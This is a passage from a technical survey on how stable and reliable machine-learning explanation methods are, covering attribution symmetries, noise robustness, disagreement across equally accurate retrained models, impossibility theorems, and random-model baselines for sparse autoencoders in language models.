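Some models give the same output when the input changes in certain ways. For example, a network that detects abnormal heartbeats may give the same answer wherever the beat occurs in the recording. These changes are called symmetries. If G is the set of symmetries of a model f, then f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

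Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, point out that the right response to a symmetry depends on the type of explanation:

- Invariance: e(gx) = e(x). An explanation that names influential training examples, or concepts present in the input, should stay the same.
- Equivariance: e(gx) = g e(x). An attribution should move with the input, so if the heartbeat occurs ten steps later, the highlighted part should too.

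Their scores measure how nearly these equations hold, averaged over all the symmetries:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g e(x)]

Here s is the cosine similarity if the explanation's entries are real numbers, and the fraction of entries that match if they are yes-or-no values. A score of 1 means the equation holds for that input, although with cosine similarity it may hold only up to a positive scale factor.

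The model f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², whose inputs are values at three time steps, shows how the reference can break equivariance. Moving every value one step later, and the last value to the start, doesn't change the output. With reference x′, integrated gradients gives feature i the score xᵢ² − x′ᵢ². If the reference is all zeros, the attribution is (1, 4, 0) for the input (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4) for the moved input (0, 1, 2), so the scores move with the values, as equivariance requires.

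With the reference (1, 0, 0), the attribution of the first input is (0, 4, 0), so the moved input should get (0, 0, 4). It gets (−1, 1, 4) instead, because the reference did not move. Averaging the cosines over the three possible positions gives an equivariance score of 0.96.

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that methods based on gradients or on removing single features are equivariant if the symmetry only rearranges the features and leaves the reference unchanged. They tested twelve methods on seven data sets, including heartbeats, molecules, point clouds, film reviews and images. The symmetries were shifts in time or across the image, reorderings of atoms, points or words, and rotations and reflections. They used 433 to 1,000 test cases per data set in the main experiments, and sampled 50 symmetries where there were too many to try all. The table shows the results for exactly invariant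 models.

| Type of explanation | Right behaviour | Score of 1 | Score below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | moves with the input | integrated gradients with an all-zero reference | Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which use random references |
| Training examples, from the model's loss | stays the same | influence functions, TracIn | none |
| Training examples, from internal values | stays the same | if the layer is invariant | possible for other layers |
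| Concepts, from internal values | stays the same | if the layer is invariant | possible for other layers |

For the molecules, only Gradient SHAP scored clearly below 1. A high score alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, because an attribution that gives every feature the same value is perfectly equivariant under any rearrangement.

Averaging any explanation over every transformed version of the input makes it invariant. In experiments with heartbeats and pictures of clothing, the invariance of concept explanations rose steadily as the average included more symmetries, reaching 1 when it included them all. However, the averaged explanation describes the whole set of transformed inputs rather than the original input. For example, if a detector finds a concept at half of the possible positions, the average is ½. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant by design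 where these exist.

Many real models are only approximately invariant, and their attributions can then change a great deal. During training, one image classifier's predictions stayed almost invariant, but its gradients lost their equivariance. The same happened in networks that had learned to ignore movement by training on randomly moved images, but whose architecture did not guarantee this invariance.

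These results don't show that the gradient is wrong. If the model is more sensitive to a feature at one position than at another, the gradient should differ, even if the outputs are nearly equal.

### Small changes that keep the prediction

The same problem arises when someone adds faint noise to a photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues found that changes too small to see can alter a saliency map drastically while the prediction stays the same. A common way to measure this is

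S(x) = max ‖E(θ, x) − E(θ, x′)‖,

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a distance ρ of x for which the model predicts the same class. A low value means that the explanation is locally stable. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity measure has this form.

Sarpong and Commey list a stricter requirement called Lipschitz stability. The difference between two explanations must never exceed a fixed number K times the distance between their inputs. The gradient of a ReLU network fails this requirement because it can jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

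Such a jump may be correct. Suppose a bank's score ignores income up to 20,000 pounds and rises by 0.1 for every thousand pounds above that. Two applicants earn 19,990 and 20,010 pounds. Their scores differ by only 0.001, but the gradient is 0 for one and 0.1 per thousand pounds for the other. Both gradients are correct, so a method that gave both applicants the same slope would be wrong about at least one of them. Integrated gradients with a reference income of 0 gives 0 and 0.001. These values are stable because they measure how much income has contributed to the score, not how a small rise would change it.

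*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) traces the gradient's instability to the model with a one-layer example, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, so between two inputs it changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖.

The bound depends only on how sharply H bends, how large the weights are and how far apart the inputs are. A smoother model would have more stable gradients even if the explanation method stayed the same.

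#### Separating the method from the model

Two recent studies try to separate instability caused by the model from instability caused by the explanation method. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations only between similar inputs that also have similar class scores. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the noisy images when the random noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent with noise of 0.06. A change in the explanation would be unsurprising in those cases. The paper's measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of an image and the explanations of similar images made by a generative network.

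The newer measure was applied to pairs of well-trained and badly trained classifiers of digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. It ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both classifiers in each pair. The older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for a photograph classifier with 83.9 per cent accuracy but fourth for one with 56.9 per cent.

The new measure may not isolate the method, even if its rankings are consistent. It uses plain distances, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make the method look ten times as robust. Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar local behaviour, as the two bank applicants show. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its scores predicted least accurately what happened when the researchers replaced groups of pixels.

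Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, build the distinction into a new method. It follows a path from the reference to the input, like integrated gradients, but divides each small change in the output among the features using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a setting. When the input changes slightly, the change in the attribution has two parts. The model-response part comes from the change in how the output rises along the path, which a faithful method should reflect. The weight-variation part comes from dividing the same rise differently among the features. The bound on the weight-variation part shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, while the bound on the model-response part doesn't depend on τ.

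On eleven image classifiers, the method was about 47 times as stable on average as the next best. Its average lead on tests that add or remove the highest-ranked pixels was only 0.44 per cent.

This stability can hide differences in how features affect the output. For f = 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2, −1). With τ = 3, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend, the new method gives about (0.73, 0.27), so x₂ gets a positive score although it lowers the output. With τ = 1,000, both features get about 0.5. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a large τ makes it hard to tell features apart. Greater stability alone is therefore no evidence of a better explanation.

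### Guaranteed limits on the change

Experiments with noise can miss the worst case, but for some methods mathematics gives an upper limit. Lin and colleagues proved one for removal-based attributions, to go with their bound for changes to the model:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ C · h · ‖x − x′‖.

The factor C depends on how the method fills in withheld features. If the method uses values that fit the remaining features, C is L + 2BM, where L is the maximum rate at which the model's output can change, B is the largest absolute output, and M measures how quickly the distribution of the withheld features shifts as the remaining ones change. Otherwise, C is L. The factor h is again 2√d for Shapley values, and √d for RISE.

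For a model with 100 features, L = 1, B = 1 and M = 2, moving the input by 0.01 can change its Shapley values by at most 0.2 if the withheld features are filled in from a reference input, and by at most 1 if they are filled in with realistic values. The bound requires only a limit on how fast the output can change, while a similar bound for the gradient would require a limit on how fast the gradient itself can change.

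Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of these attributions depends mostly on how stable the model is. In their experiments, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights had more stable Shapley values. But L is hard to compute for a realistic network, so the theorem seldom gives a usable number.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this difficulty by treating the model and the explanation method as a black box:

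1. Make 100 copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute a map for each copy, and label the top K per cent of the pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that it would occur in more than 75 per cent of noisy copies. Otherwise, give no guarantee for that pixel.

The certified labels stay the same, with 99.9 per cent confidence, under every change to the image with a total length below R = σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee applies to the labels from this noisy vote, not to the original map, and covers only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

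Even so, the methods differed greatly when Anani and colleagues tested twelve of them on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input layer of ResNet-18, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost none.

To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers joined four images of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important fell in the image of the class being explained. At the final layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation had high certification rates but did no better than chance on this test, because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern each time.

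Anani and colleagues found that RISE and LRP gave the best balance of stability, localisation and the effect of deleting the certified pixels on the prediction. This result concerns only noise in the input, so it doesn't offset the failures of LRP rules on implementation invariance and weight randomisation.

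## Models that agree on the data but differ elsewhere

Implementation invariance applies only to models that agree on every possible input, and separate training runs almost never produce such a pair. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites experiments in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced a very different trained network. In practice, people compare models that agree in a weaker sense, such as only on realistic inputs, only to within a small error, or only in overall accuracy. Under each of these conditions, common methods can explain the two models very differently.

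### The same outputs on all realistic data

Suppose a machine has two thermometers whose readings, x₁ and x₂, are always equal while both work. Three models use these readings:

a(x) = x₁, b(x) = x₂, c(x) = 2x₁ − x₂.

When both thermometers read t, the outputs are t, t and 2t − t = t, so the models can't be distinguished by testing them on realistic data. Their gradients are their coefficients: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). Because the models are linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same three vectors for the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0).

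All of these attributions are correct, because each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays the same, and the models respond differently to that change. If the temperature is 1 but the second thermometer fails and reads 0, the models output 1, 0 and 2. An explanation needs to distinguish the models if it is for someone preparing for such failures, but not if it is for someone who only wants to know how the output varies in normal operation.

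The two entries of each of the three gradients sum to 1, because raising both readings by one degree raises every output by one. The realistic data therefore determine the sum of the two entries but not the value of each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations account equally well for the same inputs and outputs.

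### Nearly the same outputs everywhere

Comparing the models on unrealistic inputs as well does not solve the problem if they only have to agree approximately. Let

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and h(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)).

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the two outputs never differ by more than 0.01. When x₁ = x₂, they are identical. But the factor of 10,000 inside the sine multiplies its slope, so the gradient of h is

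(1 + 100·cos(10,000(x₁ − x₂)), 1 − 100·cos(10,000(x₁ − x₂))).

For the input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the path (t, t). The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0 along this path, so the cosine is always 1 and the gradient is (101, −99). Each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is also (101, −99). The attribution for f is (1, 1). Both attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires.

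Completeness would have prevented this if there were only one feature, because it would fix that feature's attribution, but with two features it fixes only the sum of their attributions. The size of the change also depends on the path. For the input (1, 0.5), the cosine would oscillate along the path, and the ripple would change x₁'s attribution by at most 0.02. The change is largest where x₁ and x₂ are equal, which is where realistic data lie if the features are duplicates.

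Shapley values with the same reference require four outputs. Writing s for 0.01·sin(10,000), which is about −0.003, we get

h(0, 0) = 0, h(1, 0) = 1 + s, h(0, 1) = 1 − s, h(1, 1) = 2.

Revealing x₁ first adds 1 + s, and revealing it second adds 2 − (1 − s), which is also 1 + s. The Shapley values are therefore 1 + s and 1 − s, or about 0.997 and 1.003. Neither can move by more than 0.01, however fast the ripple oscillates. This is consistent with the bound that Lin and colleagues proved for Shapley values. Shapley values compare the model's outputs, whereas integrated gradients uses its slopes.

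However, Shapley values with a fixed reference do not solve the thermometer problem, because they use the models' outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). These inputs never occur in the realistic data, and the outputs of models a and b differ by 1 on them.

People have also deliberately altered models to change their explanations while the predictions stayed practically the same.

### Equally accurate models from different training runs

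The examples above are artificial, but ordinary retraining also produces models with similar accuracy and different attributions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three tabular and two image data sets, with 100 networks for each condition. They varied the initial weights, the order of the data, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), or all three at once. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

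For up to about 50 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at least two of these near-best networks predicted different classes. A typical pair disagrees on fewer images, because an image counts even if only one network dissents.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only between networks that predicted the same class for an input, and measured how many top-ranked features the explanations shared. On the tabular data, this overlap was generally lowest when the networks started from different weights, and higher when they differed only in data order or dropout. The pattern was similar for the gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a method that covers parts of the input. On the images, the source of randomness mattered less, and selecting models with a stricter accuracy margin hardly changed the overlap.

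For language models, the result depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) further trained 200 copies of the language model RoBERTa on the simple task of sorting ten-word sentences by whether they contained the name "John" or "James". They selected 100 copies that were equally accurate and used LRP to score the words in texts on which all 100 agreed. They then correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the others.

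The correlation was close to 1, but it fell to about 0.7 for the second class when a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked that class. The models still classified every test sentence correctly. LRP can only score words that are present, and no word in the second-class sentences was responsible for the answer.

If each explanation is a common part plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average implies a correlation of only about 0.5 (roughly 0.7 squared) between two individual models. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights, except in their final classification layer, so training from scratch might produce even more variation.

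Loncour and colleagues found the same dependence on the task in real texts. Explanations were more stable when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8 per cent accuracy) than when they distinguished French news reports from opinion pieces (about 96 per cent). They suspect that vocabulary separates the classes more clearly in the abstracts, although the two sets of texts also differed in length and language. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) had used the same approach for French journalism, selecting 100 equivalent models from 200.

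The level of detail in an explanation also affects its stability. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes, each trained with four random seeds. For any two seeds, the gradient ranked the same stop first only about half the time, but the most important family of features was the same in 63 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of network. The ranking of individual stops was unstable because many stops had nearly equal scores.

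#### Variation from the explanation method

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that stability studies often mix differences between trained models with randomness in the explanation method. Changing the model's seed and the explanation method's seed one at a time separates the two. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this for networks trained on data from online courses, with five seeds for each. Retraining the model changed the importance scores far more than rerunning the explanation method did, and for two of the courses rerunning it changed almost nothing.

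#### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this disagreement is unavoidable for rankings. No ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another, equally good, relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that reflects each model must put income first for one and second for the other. It can stay the same after retraining only if it ranks the two features as tied. The researchers also had a computer check the theorem.

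The theorem requires that retraining can reverse the order. This is likely when features are strongly correlated and equally useful. Gradient-boosted trees, which build up a prediction from many small decision trees, tend to give more importance to whichever feature they happen to use first. In the paper's idealised analysis, that feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is about 5.3, so a feature chosen by chance can appear clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

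### What averaging can achieve

One response is to train many models and average their attributions. For the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the average of the signed attributions equals the attribution of the averaged model, provided that the input and the reference or background sample stay the same. For example, the average of thermometer models a and b is (x₁ + x₂)/2, with gradient (½, ½). This gradient correctly explains the averaged model but not model a, in which the second thermometer has no effect.

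Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, averaged the models themselves. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights and tested this on five financial data sets. Explanations from two separate groups of averaged networks agreed more than those from two single networks, but plain averaging required an impractical number of models. Two additions that took less computation than training more networks also helped. One added noise to the weights of each trained network, and the other included intermediate networks along paths of nearly constant loss between pairs of trained ones. With the same number of trained networks, combining the two improved on plain averaging by up to five times.

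The number of models needed depends on how different the features really are. Caraker and colleagues give the formula

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the average gap in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap between training runs. Since 2.71 is 1.645², an average over M models will put the pair in the wrong order about 5 per cent of the time if the gaps are normally distributed. A gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 requires 25 models. A gap of 0.05 requires 98. If the features are equally important on average, no number is enough, and the honest result is a tie. In their experiments, averaging at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent, at the price of reporting such ties.

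An averaged explanation can also fail to describe any of the models it was averaged over. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reconstructed a published method for selecting genes linked to a disease and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged explanation listed 50 genes. The closest model had only 23 of them in its own top 50, and none of the 50 was in every model's top 50. These models differed in their training data, so the result reflects more than the effect of random seeds.

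Changing only the random seed had a milder effect in another of Bensmail's experiments, on models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Boosted trees trained with different seeds largely agreed on one explanation. Most of the neural networks also agreed with each other, but a minority gave attributions with the opposite signs. Averaging the signed scores would partly cancel these opposing attributions, so the disagreement would look like weak importance. It is therefore safest to check how the individual explanations are distributed before averaging them.

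### Different behaviour, the same attribution

Models that behave differently can also receive the same attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this can make an attribution useless for predicting how a model's output changes near an input, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

Two models with one feature show the problem:

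p(x) = x, and q(x) = 3x for x ≤ 1 but 4 − x for x > 1.

Both models output 2 at x = 2 and 0 at the reference x = 0, so any complete attribution is 2 for both. But raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output of p to 3 and lowers that of q to 1. The positive attribution correctly indicates that the output is higher at 2 than at 0, but it doesn't show how the output would change if x increased further.

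The reverse also happens. If we replace p below x = 1 with a straight line from −5 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, the model behaves the same between 1 and 3, but its attribution at x = 2 rises from 2 to 7. Someone interested only in inputs near 2 would get a different explanation because the model changed far from those inputs.

#### The assumptions and the theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. If there are several reference inputs, completeness uses the model's average output over them. The proof needs linearity only for models that are sums of single-feature functions, where each feature must receive the attribution that its own function would receive alone. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions on the model, and so do Shapley values that fill in withheld features independently of the remaining ones.

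Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature can vary continuously in an interval around its current value, and that some reference inputs lie outside that interval. They further assume that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Now choose two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and must decide which behaviour the model has. Let A be the probability of a correct answer for the rising model that is hardest for the user's rule, and B the same for the falling models. The theorem says that

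A + B ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case no rule based on the attribution does better than guessing.

The proof generalises the example. For any behaviour inside the interval, one can choose the slope outside it to make the attribution equal any desired number. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. If the user's rule answers "rising" with probability r given that attribution, it is right with probability r for the rising model and 1 − r for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, and taking the worst case over all models can only lower the total. The argument extends to models with more features by linearity.

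The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misread it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

#### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions in practice, because a worst-case result does not show that they fail for the networks people train. They used five tabular and three image data sets, and trained ten networks from different seeds for each. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the correct answers by varying the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction.

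Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. In the example, the gradient at x = 2 is 1 for p and −1 for q, so it gives the right direction for small changes, but it can give the wrong direction for larger ones. The theorem also does not cover Shapley values computed by filling in withheld features with realistic values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

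Users can still find the answer by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many evaluations this takes for ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. If changing the features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect this with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for questions about a few features at a time.

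### Keeping to realistic directions

If models differ only on inputs that never occur, one remedy is to ignore those inputs. For the thermometers, the only realistic change is for both readings to move by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). Keeping only the part of the gradient in this direction replaces both entries with their average. The gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all become (½, ½). In the second example, (101, −99) becomes (1, 1), the same as for the model without the ripple.

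Shapley values can achieve the same by filling in a withheld feature with values that fit the others. If one thermometer reads 1, the other must too, so all three models output 1 as soon as either reading is known. If their average output is 0, the first reading revealed adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each receives ½ when averaged over both orders. This version meets the condition that Lin and colleagues call strong implementation invariance, because it evaluates the models only on realistic inputs.

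The drawback of this remedy is that the second thermometer receives ½ even for model a, which ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which such Shapley values gave large attributions to irrelevant features. An engineer who relied on this explanation would not learn that model a keeps working when the second thermometer fails but model b does not.

Realistic inputs can also be hard to identify. The thermometers follow a simple rule, but for photographs or text someone has to estimate which values occur together. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimating averages over many features at once. Two analysts with different estimates could get different explanations of the same model.

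The remedy also does not guarantee a stable ranking. Caraker and colleagues show that their impossibility result still holds for these Shapley values when two features have equal causal effects. In the extreme case of the thermometers, the attributions tie, so any order between them is arbitrary.

### Reporting a range over models

An explanation can instead show the disagreement. Bensmail describes methods by Fisher and colleagues that report the lowest and highest importance a feature has among all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements that hold for every such model. In the thermometer example, the first reading ranks higher in model a and the second ranks higher in model b, so their method would not rank either above the other.

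The range of importance depends on which models are allowed. Any model of the form kx₁ + (1 − k)x₂ fits the thermometer data perfectly, including 1,001x₁ − 1,000x₂. The importance of a single reading has no limits if k can be any number, but lies between 0 and 1 if neither weight can be negative. The two importances always add up to 1, so reporting a total for a group of duplicate features is more informative than reporting a range for each.

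In practice the range covers only the models someone has trained, so it may miss equally good ones that training rarely reaches. The type of model also matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that tree-based and linear models can classify a person identically but imply different steps for changing the decision. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged attribution with a measure of spread, such as how often each feature is among the most important.

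The range of a feature's importance across equally accurate models shows how far the data determine which features matter. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's own model did, which does not depend on other models. But if the main reason for the refusal would be different under half of the equally accurate models, the bank should not present the reason it found in its own model as a fact about who repays loans.

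## Random baselines for explanations of a language model's internals

An attribution for a language model scores the words in its input. To find out what the model represents between input and output, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. They can train a probe to detect a chosen property in these numbers, train a sparse autoencoder to split them into simpler components, or have another language model describe them in plain English.

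Unlike the gradient, these explainers learn from data themselves, so they may find patterns in the activations that the explained model never learned. Random baselines measure how well an explainer scores without the model's learning.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a film review is positive, turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

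Researchers fit the probe's weights w and bias b to labelled examples and measure its accuracy on new ones. To predict a number, such as a latitude, they leave out the sigmoid σ. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property, but the model may not use that information.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder computes

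z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.

The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, determines how active each feature j is. The decoder supplies the feature's direction dⱼ, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. The function f is a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest values. In the standard version, training lowers the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where the sum penalises the use of many features. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is then 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, and the penalty favours the single feature because 5 is less than 7.

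The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always returning the average activation.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides software that uses language models instead. One model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words for measurements". Another model uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. In a version of this test called fuzzing, the second model is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A common score is the probability that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

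### Randomising the model or the explainer

An experimenter can randomise the weights of the model being explained and train a new explainer on the resulting activations. If the new explainer gets the same score as the original, the score does not depend on what the model learned. This applies the 2018 weight-randomisation test to language models.

The experimenter can also keep the trained model and fix part of the explainer at random values. If the score stays the same, the score does not depend on training that part. But the activations still reflect what the model has learned, so this baseline cannot show whether an explanation depends on the model's weights.

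### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on four variants of each model and on a control in which they expected descriptions to fail.

| Variant | What is random |
|---|---|
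| Trained | nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | all weights, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | all weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before training |
| Noise control | the input: every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, while the weights stay trained |

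Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers, and up to 32 features could be active at once. Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random variants overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random variants. The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more than the step-0 model did, perhaps because they kept the typical size of the trained weights.

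An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, published in 2023, found instead that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The two results may be compatible, since Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for the random variants of their smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

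#### Features that respond to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the random models' features to be simpler, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t in the feature's most active examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that is active on only one token has entropy 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has entropy log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but was generally lower in the random ones and did not rise in this way.

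Their examples show why such features still get good descriptions. One feature of a random model was active on "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Naming the token is enough to predict where such a feature will be active, even though the token's uses have nothing else in common.

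High entropy alone doesn't indicate learning, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. The control's features were active on many unrelated tokens and had poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high description scores. This combination is still only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature for punctuation marks would also have both.

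#### Structure that survives random layers

A random network does not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is h = Dz + noise, where z contains a few active concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z + W·noise.

Multiplying h by W changes the concepts' directions but not which concepts are active, so an autoencoder trained on Wh can find the structure that was already in h. Text has this structure because most words are rare, and a random network that gives each token a fixed vector preserves it.

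Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, the results were easier to reconstruct from a few features than the word vectors themselves. Pure noise and artificial data with a known sparse structure also became almost equally sparse after passing through such a network. The study does not establish whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in Pythia.

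An autoencoder trained on a random model may therefore describe that model correctly. The 2018 test compared two explanations of one image, whereas this experiment compares the average scores of two sets of features. Two entirely different sets could have the same average. The result shows that the description score hardly depends on the model's training, but the autoencoder's features may depend on it a great deal. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

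### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. They trained three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions dⱼ stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
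- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which activations each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the abstract, the baselines score 0.87 against the fully trained autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Probing measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

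These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the results for one common type of autoencoder show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

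The random baselines come close to the fully trained autoencoder but do not equal it. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

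#### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its random starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

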